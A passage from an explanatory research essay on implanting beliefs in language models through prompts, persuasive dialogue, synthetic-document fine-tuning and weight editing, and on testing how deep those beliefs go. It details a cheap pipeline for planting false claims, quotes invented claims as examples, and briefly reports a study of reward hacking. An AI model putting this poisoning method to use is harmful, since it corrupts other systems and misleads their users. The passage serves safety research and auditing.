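Here $o$ is the odds, $b$ is the log of the prior odds and $\gamma$ is the weight of the evidence. The term $am$ represents activation steering, in which researchers push a model towards a concept by adding a vector to its activations with strength $m$. The term $am$ is zero without steering.

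In an example with invented numbers, a model initially assigns the concept a probability of 2%, with $\gamma = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$. The starting probability gives $b = \log(0.02/0.98) \approx -3.89$.

| Examples in the context ($N$) | Log odds ($-3.89 + \sqrt{N}$) | Probability of the concept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3.89 | 2% |
| 4 | −1.89 | 13% |
| 9 | −0.89 | 29% |
| 16 | 0.11 | 53% |
| 25 | 1.11 | 75% |
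| 64 | 4.11 | 98% |

The probability passes one half when the evidence cancels the prior, at

$$N^* = \left(\frac{-b}{\gamma}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)} = 3.89^2 \approx 15.$$

If the starting probability were 0.1% instead of 2%, $b$ would be −6.91 and $N^*$ about 48, so a claim one-twentieth as probable would need about three times as many examples.

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on Llama 3.1 8B and two other models of similar size. The context held up to 128 exchanges in which an assistant answered yes-or-no questions as, for instance, a narcissist or a moral nihilist would. For Llama, the formula's predictions at steering strengths left out of the fitting correlated at 0.98 with the model's average probabilities. The fit is excellent, but the examples were consistent answers in a fixed format, and persuasive arguments are much less uniform.

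The persuasion results fit the account only loosely. Diminishing returns could explain why stated beliefs shifted early in Geng and colleagues' experiments, and the gradual loss of confidence before a change of answer looks like the effect of accumulating evidence. But the formula has no term for who is speaking or for an instruction to resist persuasion, and both affected Huang and colleagues' results.

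The account can be extended to fine-tuning, though Bigelow and colleagues did not test this. A prompt would add evidence for the implanted claim, training would presumably raise $b$, and an objection would subtract from the total. Because only the total matters, a prompted model and an SDF model with the same log odds should yield equally to the same objection. But Slocum and colleagues found that the prompted models yielded much more.

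One possible explanation is that the odds actually differed. Log odds of 4 and 9 correspond to probabilities of 98.2% and 99.99%, which are too close for a test of ordinary length to distinguish. An objection that lowered the log odds by 5 would reduce the first probability to 27% but leave the second at 98%. Another possibility is that an objection weakens a prompted claim more because it gives the model a reason to discount the prompt itself. The two routes differ in degree if the first explanation is right, but in kind if the second is.

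### No study has tried both dialogue and training

No published study appears to have installed the same claims by both persuasive dialogue and SDF. The studies by Geng, Huang and Du and their respective colleagues included no SDF models for comparison. Slocum and colleagues used debate only to talk models out of claims that a prompt or training had already installed. Their many-shot variant looks like a conversation, but a researcher scripted both sides and nobody had to overcome the model's objections. Sutradhar and Roger compared plain prompting, their trained prompt-reader and ordinary SDF in the same base model, but they gave the model each fact as a bare statement or a document, not through dialogue.

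Slocum's and Huang's groups both used Llama 3.3 70B, which is the nearest thing to a link between their studies. In the Huang group's experiments, the model's robustness without extra tactics was 45.3% on general facts and 12.7% on medical questions, so four messages were often enough to overturn a correct answer. The tests asked only for yes or no, so they don't show whether the model would have used the false answer in a calculation or defended it against a critic.

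A belief installed by dialogue could be deeper or shallower than one installed by a system prompt. It could be deeper because, by the end of a successful conversation, the context contains the model's own concessions as well as the persuader's case, and in experiments by Bigelow and colleagues, an assistant's earlier answers shifted its later ones. It could be shallower because a system prompt normally comes from the developer, whom the model has reason to trust, whereas a persuader is one party to a dispute, and the next speaker may be equally persuasive. To find out, researchers could have one model persuade another of each of the 24 false claims, leave the transcript in the context, and run the tests used on the SDF models.

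## Installing a belief by training on synthetic documents

Models acquire most of their knowledge in pre-training, from many documents that mention the same fact for different reasons. Synthetic-document fine-tuning imitates this process for a single false claim. In *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025) described an earlier version of the method, adapted from pipelines in previous safety research. They tried it on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 3.3 70B and several OpenAI models. Slocum and colleagues kept the main steps and made a masked tag and ordinary web text standard. They also varied the procedure to find out which parts matter, and put the resulting beliefs through harder tests.

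### From one description to 40,000 documents

A language model first extracts key facts from the universe context, for example that professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F. For each key fact, it lists types of document that might naturally mention it, including academic papers, news articles and textbooks. It then generates specific ideas for each type. One idea for a news article might be a food column about why home-made cakes sink in the middle. Finally, the model writes full documents from each idea.

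In the last step, the model criticises each document and rewrites it to remove unfilled placeholders such as "[Name Here]", contradictions of the universe context, and places where the true fact appears by mistake. Slocum and colleagues ended up with 40,000 documents for each claim, averaging about 500 tokens (words and word fragments) each. They put the same short tag in front of every document and mixed in 40,000 pages of ordinary web text from C4, a public collection.

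### Training the model to predict the documents

The model then trains on this mixture much as it did in pre-training, by learning to predict each token from the ones before it. Write $t_1, \dots, t_n$ for the tokens of a synthetic document and $g$ for the tag. The loss, which training tries to reduce, is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(t_i \mid g, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}).$$

Suppose a document contains the sentence "Preheat the oven to 450°F", and the model gives "450" a probability of 0.01. That token adds 4.6 to the loss. Once training has raised the probability to 0.9, the token adds only 0.1. The formula has no term for whether the sentence is true or for predicting the tag $g$. The model receives the tag as input but isn't trained to produce it, which researchers call masking the tag.

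Instead of adjusting every weight, Slocum and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each original weight matrix $W$ and learns a small correction to it:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA.$$

$B$ has $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. Wang and colleagues used $r = 64$ and $\alpha = 128$ for open-weight models. If $W$ has 8,192 rows and columns, it contains 67 million numbers, while $B$ and $A$ together contain about one million with $r = 64$.

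An even smaller correction can install a false belief. With $r = 1$, the smallest possible, Slocum and colleagues got much weaker beliefs from one pass through the documents but strong ones from ten. Still, Wang and colleagues found that training all the weights implanted egregious claims in Llama 3.3 70B better than LoRA did.

### How much text a belief takes

Slocum and colleagues trained models on four amounts of text. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote most of their documents, at a cost of about $80 for 40,000. The smaller costs in the table are proportional to that figure.

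| Documents | Tokens | Approximate cost of writing them | Typical result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 250,000 | $1 | Too few to implant most claims |
| 2,000 | 1 million | $4 | Belief starts to emerge |
| 10,000 | 5 million | $20 | High belief in subtle claims and events before the cutoff, on direct questions |
| 40,000 | 20 million | $80 | Further gains on egregious claims and on Context Comparison |

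A cheaper model, GPT-4.1 nano, could write the full set of documents for about $16. When Slocum and colleagues repeated a smaller set of documents while keeping the length of training fixed, belief in plausible claims held up, but belief in egregious claims weakened. For the claim about "ignore below" comments, the belief rate on open-ended questions fell from 80% to 50% when they used 2,000 documents, repeated about twenty times, instead of 40,000 distinct ones.

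Writing the documents costs little. Having to write new documents and run training again for each new set of claims is a larger inconvenience, which Sutradhar and Roger avoided with their tagged facts. Their method needed only 200 to 500 documents for each training fact, compared with the 10,000 they used for each ordinary SDF model.

### Consistent documents matter more than credible ones

Slocum and colleagues tested what makes a document effective by starting with a deliberately poor set. The documents contradicted the universe context in places, supported the claim only vaguely and were obviously written by a machine. Claude then revised them several times, focusing on a different fault each time. Belief rose substantially when the revision made the documents agree with the universe context or state the claim more directly. Making them more realistic helped much less.

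Wang and colleagues first reported that the revision step greatly strengthened belief. Two months later they discovered that, because of a bug, the model writing the first drafts had never received the universe context. The drafts were therefore sometimes inconsistent, and revision had been correcting them. With the bug fixed, revision helped only modestly. Slocum and colleagues likewise found that one round of revision improved belief, while a second made no difference or did slight harm.

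Slocum and colleagues found that changing the authorities cited in their finished documents had little effect on belief, although some earlier research had suggested that models learn to trust reliable-looking sources. One version replaced invented experts and institutions with famous real ones, another used believable invented names, and a third removed every name and sign of authority. Replacing technical language with everyday language did lower belief on some tests, most of all on Context Comparison, where the model has to weigh two highly technical descriptions. That revision also made the documents more generic, so the drop may have little to do with authority.

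Every synthetic document in these experiments supported the same claim, though. Credibility might matter more if half the documents gave 450°F and the other half 350°F, since it would then provide a basis for favouring one group.

The documents do not have to look human-written. Llama absorbed the claims even though, before training, it rated most of the documents as highly artificial, often nearly as artificial as documents with an explicit warning at the top. After training, it rated the documents about its implanted claim as more realistic than before, and it rated those about the Kansas vote as more realistic than a sample of real web pages.

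Wang and colleagues also trained one model on real news about events after its knowledge cutoff, and another on synthetic documents about the same events, with equal numbers of tokens. The synthetic documents taught the events about as well as the real news did, and sometimes better. The comparison covered only true events, since the web contains few real documents about invented ones.

The format of the text makes some difference. In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, training on documents implanted claims better than training on the same amount of plain explanatory text. But Wang and colleagues found that a million tokens of reworded universe contexts worked about as well as documents on an early version of Context Comparison. Varying the documents seems to matter mainly for whether a belief spreads to other tasks.

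### Training on chats

The training text can also be conversations. Slocum and colleagues had a model invent exchanges in which an assistant brings up the claim while answering a user. In one, a user planning a course for apprentice chefs asks for reading on baking temperatures, and the assistant replies that professionals universally recognise 450°F as the right setting.

Developers who fine-tune a model on chats usually mask the user's words and train only on the assistant's replies. Training this way implanted claims less well than training on documents. When Slocum and colleagues trained on both speakers' words, chats worked as well as documents. This may be because a model trained only on the replies learns a way of answering certain questions, while a model also trained on the user's words learns to predict the claim from any speaker. The larger amount of training text could also explain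 the difference.

Some models do not seem to need training on the user's messages to take on a belief. OpenAI does not offer training on plain documents, and according to Wang and colleagues, its fine-tuning service trains only on assistant replies. Slocum and colleagues therefore used chats to train the GPT-4.1 models, which accepted the implanted claims very readily.

Fine-tuning on conversations can instill opinions as well as facts. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* describes models fine-tuned on liberal or conservative conversations. The models' political views shifted, though less on questions further from the training topics. The training still influenced a separate task that measured gender bias.

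### Documents labelled as false

Slocum and colleagues put a warning at the top of every training document saying that it was false, which should stop a model from believing the contents if it learns as a careful reader does. The short version described the text as a synthetic document meant to make language models believe something false. A longer version also summarised the universe context and identified the untrue parts. Another version called the text a fake document from "Makebelievistan".

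The warnings weakened belief in egregious claims but had little or no effect on more plausible ones. When asked directly whether the documents were trustworthy, the model could notice the warning and recognise that the documents were false. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the model either doesn't use this ability during training or uses it and absorbs the information anyway.

Training the model to pretend that the claims were true gave a very different result. The training text consisted of chats, each with a system prompt that gave the universe context, called it false and instructed the assistant to act as if it were true. When questioned in the usual way without the system prompt, the model did not believe the claims, even the plausible ones.

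| Training text | Plausible claims | Egregious claims |
|---|---|---|
| Documents with a warning | Still implanted | Weaker belief |
| Chats with a warning | Still implanted | Weaker belief |
| Documents with an instruction to pretend | Partly implanted; much lower on Context Comparison | Not implanted |
| Chats with an instruction to pretend | Not implanted | Not implanted |

Slocum and colleagues explain this by role-play. A chat model normally answers as a truthful assistant, but it can also play a character. They propose that the instruction to pretend switches the model into such a role, so training changes how it plays the role and leaves its ordinary beliefs as they were. A warning alone gives the model no role to play, so training changes its ordinary beliefs. This would also explain why the instruction works less well on documents, since a model predicting a textbook page isn't speaking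 as anyone in particular. The explanation remains a hypothesis, because they inferred it from the models' answers and did not measure where in the network the changes occurred.

The loss formula suggests another possible explanation. The system prompt in the pretending chats contains the whole false story, so the model can predict the assistant's replies from the prompt and has less need to store the story in its weights. Sutradhar and Roger rely on a similar effect to tie each belief to its tag. The short warning contains no information about baking, so the model has to get "450" from its weights.

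This explanation doesn't fit all the results either, because the longer warning also summarised the false story and training still implanted plausible claims. One could test the two explanations by training on chats that tell the assistant to play a misinformed character without saying what the character believes. These chats should implant the claim if the protection comes from having the story in the prompt, but not if it comes from role-play.

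The finding about warnings may have limited relevance to ordinary text about falsehoods. A newspaper's fact-check, for instance, gives reasons throughout why the claim is wrong, whereas these documents carried one notice and then presented the claim as true from beginning to end.

### A claim that comes up uninvited

A model just trained on thousands of documents about one subject tends to bring that subject up. Slocum and colleagues trained models on documents claiming that advisers to the US drug regulator had voted unanimously for Relyvrio, a treatment for the nerve disease ALS. These models mentioned Relyvrio when asked about careers in healthcare policy, and put it into the plot of a novel about a pharmaceutical salesman. Slocum and colleagues call this effect increased salience, and count any mention of the subject towards it, whether or not the model gets the facts right.

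The loss encourages this behaviour because, if every training document is about Relyvrio, a model can predict the documents better by giving Relyvrio a higher probability everywhere. The tag and the web text weaken this effect. The tag comes before every synthetic document and no web page, so the model can learn to raise the subject's probability only after the tag, which users never type. Wang and colleagues had used the same tag with OpenAI models because the fine-tuning service required a user message before each document.

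Web text alone reduced the unwanted mentions, and the masked tag reduced them further. Without the web text, mentions increased again. When Slocum and colleagues trained on the tag instead of masking it, belief in the claim fell on some tests. They also tried alternatives, such as excluding the first third of each document from the loss and replacing the tag with a summary of the document, but some of these weakened belief. Training on fewer documents also cut the mentions sharply but weakened belief. Even with both the web text and the masked tag, the final models raised the subject somewhat more often than the original model did.

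When Slocum and colleagues told models that they had recently learned something false, some of those trained without the tag and web text could name the implanted claim. But they named it about equally often when told that they had learned something true, so they were probably reporting whatever was most salient rather than recognizing an error. With the tag and web text, a single question of this kind almost never revealed the claim, although a second model that questioned the trained models over four turns often helped them find it.

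Asking the model whether it had any surprising beliefs was also an effective way to find the planted one. The synthetic documents contained words for surprise much more often than ordinary web pages do, presumably because the model that wrote them treated the claims as unusual. This is a problem for auditing tests, since an auditor could find a planted flaw with one lucky question.

There may be subtler side effects. Wang and colleagues found little change in the general abilities of Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, but large losses in GPT-4o-mini, which they attributed to the awkward way they had to train it. Sutradhar and Roger also found no measurable loss on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. They then asked their models whether various things were real or fictional. If $p(e)$ is the probability a model gives to $e$ being real, their measure is

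$$\text{average } p(e) \text{ over real things} - \text{average } p(e) \text{ over fictional things},$$

which is 1 for a model that separates them perfectly and 0 for one that can't separate them at all. The fictional things included Hogwarts and an invented river, the Ondari. Ordinary SDF on a single false fact weakened this ability, while their tag-reading model kept most of it. A model that has accepted one invented world may therefore have become more credulous about others, in a way that standard tests of ability miss.

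### AlphaEdit changes the weights but rarely the belief

Unlike prompting, SDF changes the model's weights. Slocum and colleagues' results with AlphaEdit, a mechanistic editing method, show that not every such change produces a firmer belief.

AlphaEdit treats a matrix $W$ inside the network as a lookup table. A vector $k$ that represents a subject goes in, and a vector $v$ with information about the subject comes out. To make the model say that the capital of France is Rome, AlphaEdit first searches for the layer that stores the association with Paris. It then takes the activations for France as $k$ and those for Rome as the new output $v^*$, and looks for a change $\Delta$ such that

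$$(W + \Delta)k \approx v^*, \qquad \Delta K_0 = 0.$$

The columns of $K_0$ are activations from other text, here 20,000 Wikipedia samples. The second condition protects the model's other knowledge by leaving the output for that text unchanged.

A universe context is much more complicated than the name of a capital, so Slocum and colleagues split each one into single-sentence claims. They had Claude 4 Sonnet rewrite the claims in the form AlphaEdit requires, with a subject, an old object and a new object. Some claims fitted this form badly. In "The amendment passed by 52%–48%", for example, nothing connects the amendment with Kansas or abortion. Adding those details creates another problem, because AlphaEdit takes the subject's vector from the subject's last token, where the activations reflect everything earlier in the sentence. The edit then attaches the new information to a combination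 of subject and context that may never occur again.

The edited models often adopted one detail or consequence of the story without the rest, and they did poorly across the tests of belief depth. Giving AlphaEdit many rewordings of each claim didn't consistently improve the results. The comparison somewhat disadvantages AlphaEdit, which was built to edit single associations, and it doesn't rule out that some direct edit could produce a deep belief. Still, it shows that a permanent change to a model's weights can leave only a shallow belief. The models trained to pretend are another example, since their weights also changed but they believed nothing new once the instruction was removed.

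### Larger and newer models

Experiments so far give little sign that more capable models are harder to fool, whether because they know more that conflicts with the claim or because they recognise what the researchers are doing. Slocum and colleagues implanted six claims in Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 1 to 72 billion weights. Larger models accepted the claims at least as readily as smaller ones on open-ended questions, where most scores were near the maximum, and more readily on the other two tests. In the GPT-4.1 family, the largest model showed the strongest belief. Wang and colleagues had earlier found about the same level of belief in egregious claims across three Claude models of increasing ability.

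The Llama figures may overstate how well the procedure works on other models, because Slocum and colleagues developed it on Llama 3.3 70B, which scored highest of the open-weight models. Gemma and some Qwen models scored about 20% lower on the harder tests.

Slocum and colleagues tested whether knowing about SDF protects a model from it. They trained a model on 40,000 paraphrases of Wang and colleagues' post about the method, then implanted claims in it as usual. The model believed the claims as much as models without that extra training did. However, a model can know that such a technique exists without recognising it in its own training, and all the models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier.

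More recently, Anthropic reported on its Alignment Science blog that it uses SDF as one part of aligning Claude, with documents consistent with the constitution that sets out how Claude should behave. In experiments mostly on Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, this training helped reduce misbehaviour in staged situations unlike those in training. This result is about behaviour, so it does not show how deeply the models believe the documents.

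*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes a less successful attempt. Models sometimes learn to exploit flaws in how a task is scored, known as reward hacking, and this can spread into broader misbehaviour. The experiment used SDF to teach a model that people had come to see reward hacking as helpful for AI safety, in the hope that it could then learn to reward hack without misbehaving more broadly. Claude Opus 4.6 helped to write the universe context, and smaller Claude models produced about 56,000 documents totalling 200 million tokens, ten times as much text as Slocum and colleagues used per claim. According to *Shallow Beliefs*, the training did not prevent the broader misbehaviour. The title implies that the belief was too shallow, but a model might also hold such a belief firmly and still not draw on it when its behaviour changes for other reasons.

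## Testing whether the model uses the belief in other tasks

Changing one fact in a model should also change the facts that follow from it. If a model is edited to say that a film star has a new son, it should also say that the son is the brother of the star's daughter. In 2023, Cohen and colleagues built RippleEdits, a benchmark of about 5,000 edits, to test whether models make such inferences. The editing methods they tried often left related facts unchanged, and stating the new fact in the prompt scored best.

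The questions in RippleEdits concern facts only one or two steps away from the edit. Slocum and colleagues wrote three tests of whether a model also uses an implanted claim in longer, open-ended work. In Downstream Tasks, the model does a practical job, such as writing code for a smart oven or building a web page with a sample recipe, and the request comes with tools and realistic requirements. Causal Implications questions concern a direct consequence of the claim without mentioning the claim, such as what heat-safety rules a commercial bakery needs. In Fermi Estimates, the model estimates a figure that would be different if the claim were true, such as what bakeries spend on maintaining their equipment.

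### How an oven temperature enters a maintenance budget

Suppose a model has to estimate one bakery's yearly maintenance budget, $B$. It might reason as follows, with invented numbers:

$$B = M + \frac{n\,c}{L(T)}.$$

$M$ is the yearly cost of maintaining mixers, fridges and other equipment, here \$2,000. The bakery has $n = 4$ ovens, and each needs a set of heating elements and door seals costing $c$ = \$1,200. $L(T)$ is the number of years a set lasts at baking temperature $T$. If a set lasts three years at 350°F and two years at 450°F, the yearly budget is \$3,600 at 350°F and \$4,400 at 450°F.

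The implanted claim affects only $L(T)$. To get from the claim to the budget, the model has to infer, without being asked about cakes, that bakery ovens run hotter than it used to assume, that hotter ovens wear out faster, and that the bakery therefore buys parts more often.

The final figure is weak evidence of what the model believes, because a model that accepts 350°F but assumes the bakery has six ovens would also arrive at \$4,400. The judge therefore looks at the reasoning. Under Slocum and colleagues' instructions, a response sides with the false claim if it treats specific details of the claim, such as baking at 450°F, as normal practice. High costs that are consistent with the claim are not enough, so a response that shortened the life of the oven parts without explaining why would not count. The test detects whether the false claim appears in the model's working, which is slightly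 different from whether the claim changed the estimate.

### Prompted and trained models answer almost alike

On these tests, prompting did about as well as training. Prompted and SDF models both acted consistently on the implanted claims in Downstream Tasks, except the egregious ones, and both used implanted claims in the more indirect reasoning of the other two tests. Some beliefs affected answers on loosely related topics, as when a false belief about the law of gravity changed estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. AlphaEdit, the mechanistic editing method, largely failed to produce knowledge that the model could use elsewhere. Results for claims about events after the knowledge cutoff are weak evidence, because the original model already scored high on them.

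Slocum and colleagues published answers from all three kinds of model for the Fibonacci trading claim, whose invented discoverer is a Dr Elena Marconi.

In the Causal Implications example, a user who is helping to redesign a master's degree in finance asks whether students should take courses in psychology and neuroscience or spend the time on quantitative methods. The prompted and SDF models both recommend psychology and neuroscience, and their answers match almost sentence for sentence. Under the same headings, both cite Marconi's research, the brain-imaging study, the analysis of 14 million trades and the hedge fund whose predictions improved by 23%. Nothing in the answers shows which model had read the claim in its prompt and which had learned it in training. The AlphaEdit model sets out the case for each option, recommends a mixture and never mentions Fibonacci.

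The Downstream Tasks example is a request to fix an underperforming trading algorithm. Both models again build Marconi's effect into their plans and write code around the Fibonacci levels. The SDF model treats her findings as established and adds made-up "neural activation coefficients" to the code. The prompted model plans to look up the research first, lists the effect alongside several other ways of predicting traders' behaviour, and switches to different price levels if the program's accuracy is too low. The prompted model may be more cautious about the claim, but one answer from each model is too little to tell.

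The AlphaEdit model also uses Fibonacci levels in its answer, although Slocum and colleagues label it as not using the implanted claim. Real traders do use these levels, and the request mentions that people seem to place orders around certain percentages. Only details such as Marconi's name or the brain-imaging study clearly come from the false story.

For the Fermi Estimates example, the models estimate the yearly tuition revenue of north-eastern US graduate programmes that combine behavioural psychology with quantitative finance.

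| Model | Programmes | Students per programme | Yearly tuition | Estimated revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDF | 14 | 68 | \$64,350 | \$66 million |
| Prompted | 23 | 20 | \$50,000 | \$23 million |
| AlphaEdit | 17 | 25 | \$55,000 | \$23.4 million |

The SDF model's total also includes a reduction for students who drop out and \$12.7 million from research partnerships. Its answer relies heavily on the false story, giving the brain-imaging study and the hedge fund's success as reasons why universities created such programmes. The prompted model's answer mentions the effect once, to explain why universities have opened these programmes. The AlphaEdit model's answer never mentions it, but the two models' totals are almost the same. The totals are therefore weak evidence of belief, as the bakery budget was.

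### Using a claim without accepting it

A model can apply a claim in its context without accepting it, so equal scores on these tests do not show that conversation and fine-tuning produce equally deep beliefs. Developers use system prompts to give models information for a task. If a shop's prompt gives the closing time as six o'clock, a competent assistant will plan a customer's visit around that. It can also use a baking temperature given in its prompt, regardless of the temperature it learned in training.

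The scoring doesn't correct for this, because the judge does not see the system prompt. In Downstream Tasks, Slocum and colleagues instruct the judge to count only specific knowledge the model could not have inferred from the task, and to choose "ambiguous" when in doubt. Marconi's name does not appear in the question, so the judge will count it as independent knowledge even if the model has just read it in the system prompt.

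Slocum and colleagues' pretending model, described earlier, also gave answers that agreed with the false claims, although it presumably did not believe them.

The tests are more informative about claims installed in the weights. The SDF model answers the question about the finance degree with no text about Marconi in its context, so the story must come from its training. If it had learned only to repeat a sentence when asked about Fibonacci ratios, it would probably have answered as the AlphaEdit model did. Success on these tests is therefore evidence against mere parroting in a trained model, but in a prompted model it shows little more than that the model understood its prompt.

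A model can state a belief without acting on it, so a failure to use the belief in other tasks is informative whether conversation or fine-tuning installed the belief. In Geng and colleagues' persuasion experiments, for example, models' behaviour and stated views often shifted by different amounts.

### Varied documents help a trained claim spread

SDF does not always produce such general beliefs. Slocum and colleagues kept the training set at 40,000 documents and varied the number of prompts they used to generate them. At the lowest setting, the training text consisted only of paraphrases of the universe context. Adding variety had little effect on answers to direct questions but greatly improved scores on the indirect tests. Someone who tested a model only with direct questions could therefore mistake a narrow belief for a deep one.

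Slocum and colleagues conclude that varied documents force the model to integrate the claim broadly into its existing knowledge. A simpler explanation is that the documents already state some of the claim's consequences. The universe context mentions some of them, and a varied collection about baking at 450°F probably includes articles on kitchen safety or the cost of equipment. A model trained on these documents could repeat a consequence that the model that wrote them had worked out, without inferring anything itself. Researchers could test this by removing every document that mentions a particular consequence and checking whether the trained model still infers it.

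Beliefs also carried over between languages. Slocum and colleagues translated their open-ended questions into Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, and SDF models gave answers that agreed with the false claims as often as in English. All the training documents were in English, so the models must have learned more than a set of English phrases. But the prompted models' scores did not change either, so this result does not distinguish fine-tuning from prompting. The translated questions were also direct, so they don't show whether the more distant consequences of the beliefs carry over.

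### Comparing the routes on the same material

A system prompt is tiny compared with the 20 million tokens of documents used to fine-tune each SDF model. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) found that Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash usually generalized better when a dataset was in its context than when it was fine-tuned on that dataset. For the largest datasets, they put only a random eighth of the documents in the context, because the documents were somewhat repetitive and very long contexts confused the model. The datasets were about fictional people or nonsense words, so the model did not already know the answers.

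| What the model had to infer | Training data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A fictional celebrity's name from a description, after seeing the name first | 3,600 examples | Context almost perfect, fine-tuning near zero |
| That glon are less dangerous than femp, from "femp are more dangerous than glon" | 100 comparisons, each appearing 10 times | Context better, by a smaller margin |
| The conclusion of a two-step logical argument | 69 examples | Context much better, fine-tuning above chance |
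| Reversed facts and logical conclusions within a connected body of knowledge | 2,200 short documents | Context better, fine-tuning above chance on reversals |
| Facts about a category when the training data give only its parent category | The same 2,200 documents | Hard by either route, with minimal gain from context |

The celebrity test shows the largest gap. The model had four names to choose from, so guessing would have given 25%, but the fine-tuned model scored close to zero. According to Lampinen and colleagues, it always preferred wrong names that it had learned to produce as answers during training, whatever the description. The training loss helps to explain why it had not learned the right ones. Training on sentences that begin with the name raises

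$$p_\theta(\text{description} \mid \text{name}),$$

whereas the test depends on

$$p_\theta(\text{name} \mid \text{description}).$$

The loss doesn't require the second probability to rise with the first. When the sentence is in the context, the model can look up the description and find the name next to it.

Fine-tuning did better on reversals when the fact belonged to a larger body of knowledge. This dataset described 110 categories of animals and objects, keeping the real relationships between them but replacing real words with nonsense ones. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that other facts support the reversed conclusion. If a model has learned that eagles have wings, that fact also links eagles with birds. A universe context might help an implanted claim in the same way, by surrounding it with related details.

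With a smaller model, Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, ordinary fine-tuning did better than context on some tests, including those that required drawing logical conclusions. Replacing the celebrities' names with nonsense words made the larger model considerably worse at using its context, so the advantage of context depends partly on how familiar the material looks.

Lampinen and colleagues then largely removed fine-tuning's disadvantage by changing the training data. They had a language model read the dataset and write rephrasings, reversals and further conclusions, which they added to the training text. Fine-tuning on the expanded dataset did about as well as putting the information in context on the celebrity test, and in many cases better on the connected body of knowledge.

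SDF does something very similar, since the model that writes the documents can work out what the claim would mean for a trade magazine or a textbook. This may be why Slocum and colleagues found prompting and SDF about equally general, while Lampinen and colleagues found a clear gap between prompting and plain fine-tuning. It also fits the less demanding explanation for why variety helps, since the writing model does some of the inference before the target model sees the documents.

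The two experiments measure somewhat different things, though. Nothing Gemini had already learned contradicted the claim that femp are more dangerous than glon, so a wrong answer meant it had failed to draw the conclusion. A model that fails to apply the 450°F claim might be relying on what it had already learned about baking. Lampinen and colleagues also tested only Gemini models, which are now several generations old.

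### Whether neighbouring beliefs change

Slocum and colleagues' tests mostly detect whether the claim itself appears in new work. The probing experiments on two small Llama 3 models, described earlier, tested more directly whether the model's other beliefs adjust. For each of three false claims, the researcher wrote 20 statements that should be more likely if the claim were true, and 20 negations of such statements. For example, if astronomers discovered a dwarf planet in 2024, schools would be more likely to have updated their science curricula in 2025. The table shows the average probability that the truth probe gave each group before and after SDF.

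| Model and claim | The claim itself | Likely consequences | Negated consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, cake baking | 0.27 → 0.80 | 0.48 → 0.75 | 0.40 → 0.34 |
| 3B, dwarf planet | 0.94 → 0.99 | 0.82 → 0.87 | 0.38 → 0.38 |
| 3B, arithmetic varies by place | 0.68 → 0.89 | 0.64 → 0.74 | 0.59 → 0.37 |
| 8B, cake baking | 0.09 → 0.47 | 0.47 → 0.45 | 0.40 → 0.35 |
| 8B, dwarf planet | 0.85 → 0.94 | 0.68 → 0.62 | 0.29 → 0.26 |
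| 8B, arithmetic varies by place | 0.40 → 0.94 | 0.44 → 0.60 | 0.54 → 0.28 |

In the smaller model, the likely consequences rose along with all three claims. In the larger model, they rose clearly only for the arithmetic claim. The cake claim rose by 0.38 in the larger model, but its consequences hardly changed. The arithmetic claim may have affected its consequences more because so many other statements depend on arithmetic, but it also had 80,000 training documents, compared with 40,000 for the cake claim.

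Some of the smaller model's wider spread was probably indiscriminate, because its probabilities for unrelated statements also shifted, while the larger model's stayed mostly stable. The wider spread therefore doesn't necessarily show deeper belief. The changes were also not fully consistent. If a statement's probability rises by 0.27, the probability of its negation should fall by 0.27, but in the smaller model the negations for the cake claim fell by only 0.06.

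Training on false claims also narrowed the gap between the average probabilities of plainly true and plainly false statements. In the 8-billion-weight model, the gap fell from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78. Training on ordinary dialogue left it unchanged, which suggests that the false content was responsible. However, training on a set of mathematics problems reduced it to 0.75, so a change of subject or style can have a similar effect.

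These results seem to conflict with those from Llama 3.3 70B, whose answers drew on implanted claims several steps removed from the question. The larger model may be better at connecting facts, or the probe may miss changes that would show up in behaviour. Both results could also be accurate. A model might write 450°F into every recipe and still expect an oven to last as long as it did before, because nothing in the task led it to work out the consequence. The probing experiments did not include a prompted model, so they don't show whether a claim in the context shifts neighbouring beliefs more than training does.

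## Testing whether the belief survives challenge

Prompted and SDF models give very similar answers when nobody disputes the claim. Slocum and colleagues also asked their open-ended questions while challenging the claim. They told the model to doubt what it had learned, asked it to find the error in a text that asserted the claim, and had a second model argue against the claim over several turns. They scored the answers the same way each time.

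### How much of a belief is left

A belief rate under challenge means little by itself. The original model may have sided with the false claim some of the time anyway, and the challenge may change the original model's answers too. It is safer to compare shifts. Let $r$ be the implanted belief rate of a model in which researchers have installed a claim, and $u$ the rate of the unmodified model under the same conditions. The shift is $r - u$, and retention is the shift left after a challenge divided by the shift before it:

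$$R = \frac{r_{\text{after}} - u_{\text{after}}}{r_{\text{before}} - u_{\text{before}}}.$$

The numbers in this example are invented.

| Invented example | Original model | Model with the claim installed | Shift (points) | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtle claim, by prompt | 10% → 10% | 90% → 30% | 80 → 20 | 25% |
| Subtle claim, by SDF | 10% → 10% | 90% → 82% | 80 → 72 | 90% |
| Event after the cutoff, by SDF | 70% → 70% | 90% → 80% | 20 → 10 | 50% |

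The challenge lowers the SDF model's belief rate by similar amounts for both claims, 8 points for one and 10 for the recent event. But the original model already gave the false answer to 70% of the questions about the recent event, so training had added only 20 points there, and the challenge removed half of that gain.

Retention is unreliable when the prompt or training changed the model's belief only slightly, because the calculation divides by that change. It can also mislead if the judge discards many answers as ambiguous. Slocum and colleagues report belief rates, not retention, so a high rate under challenge is weaker evidence that an installed belief survived when the claim concerns events after the knowledge cutoff.

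### Told to answer from first principles

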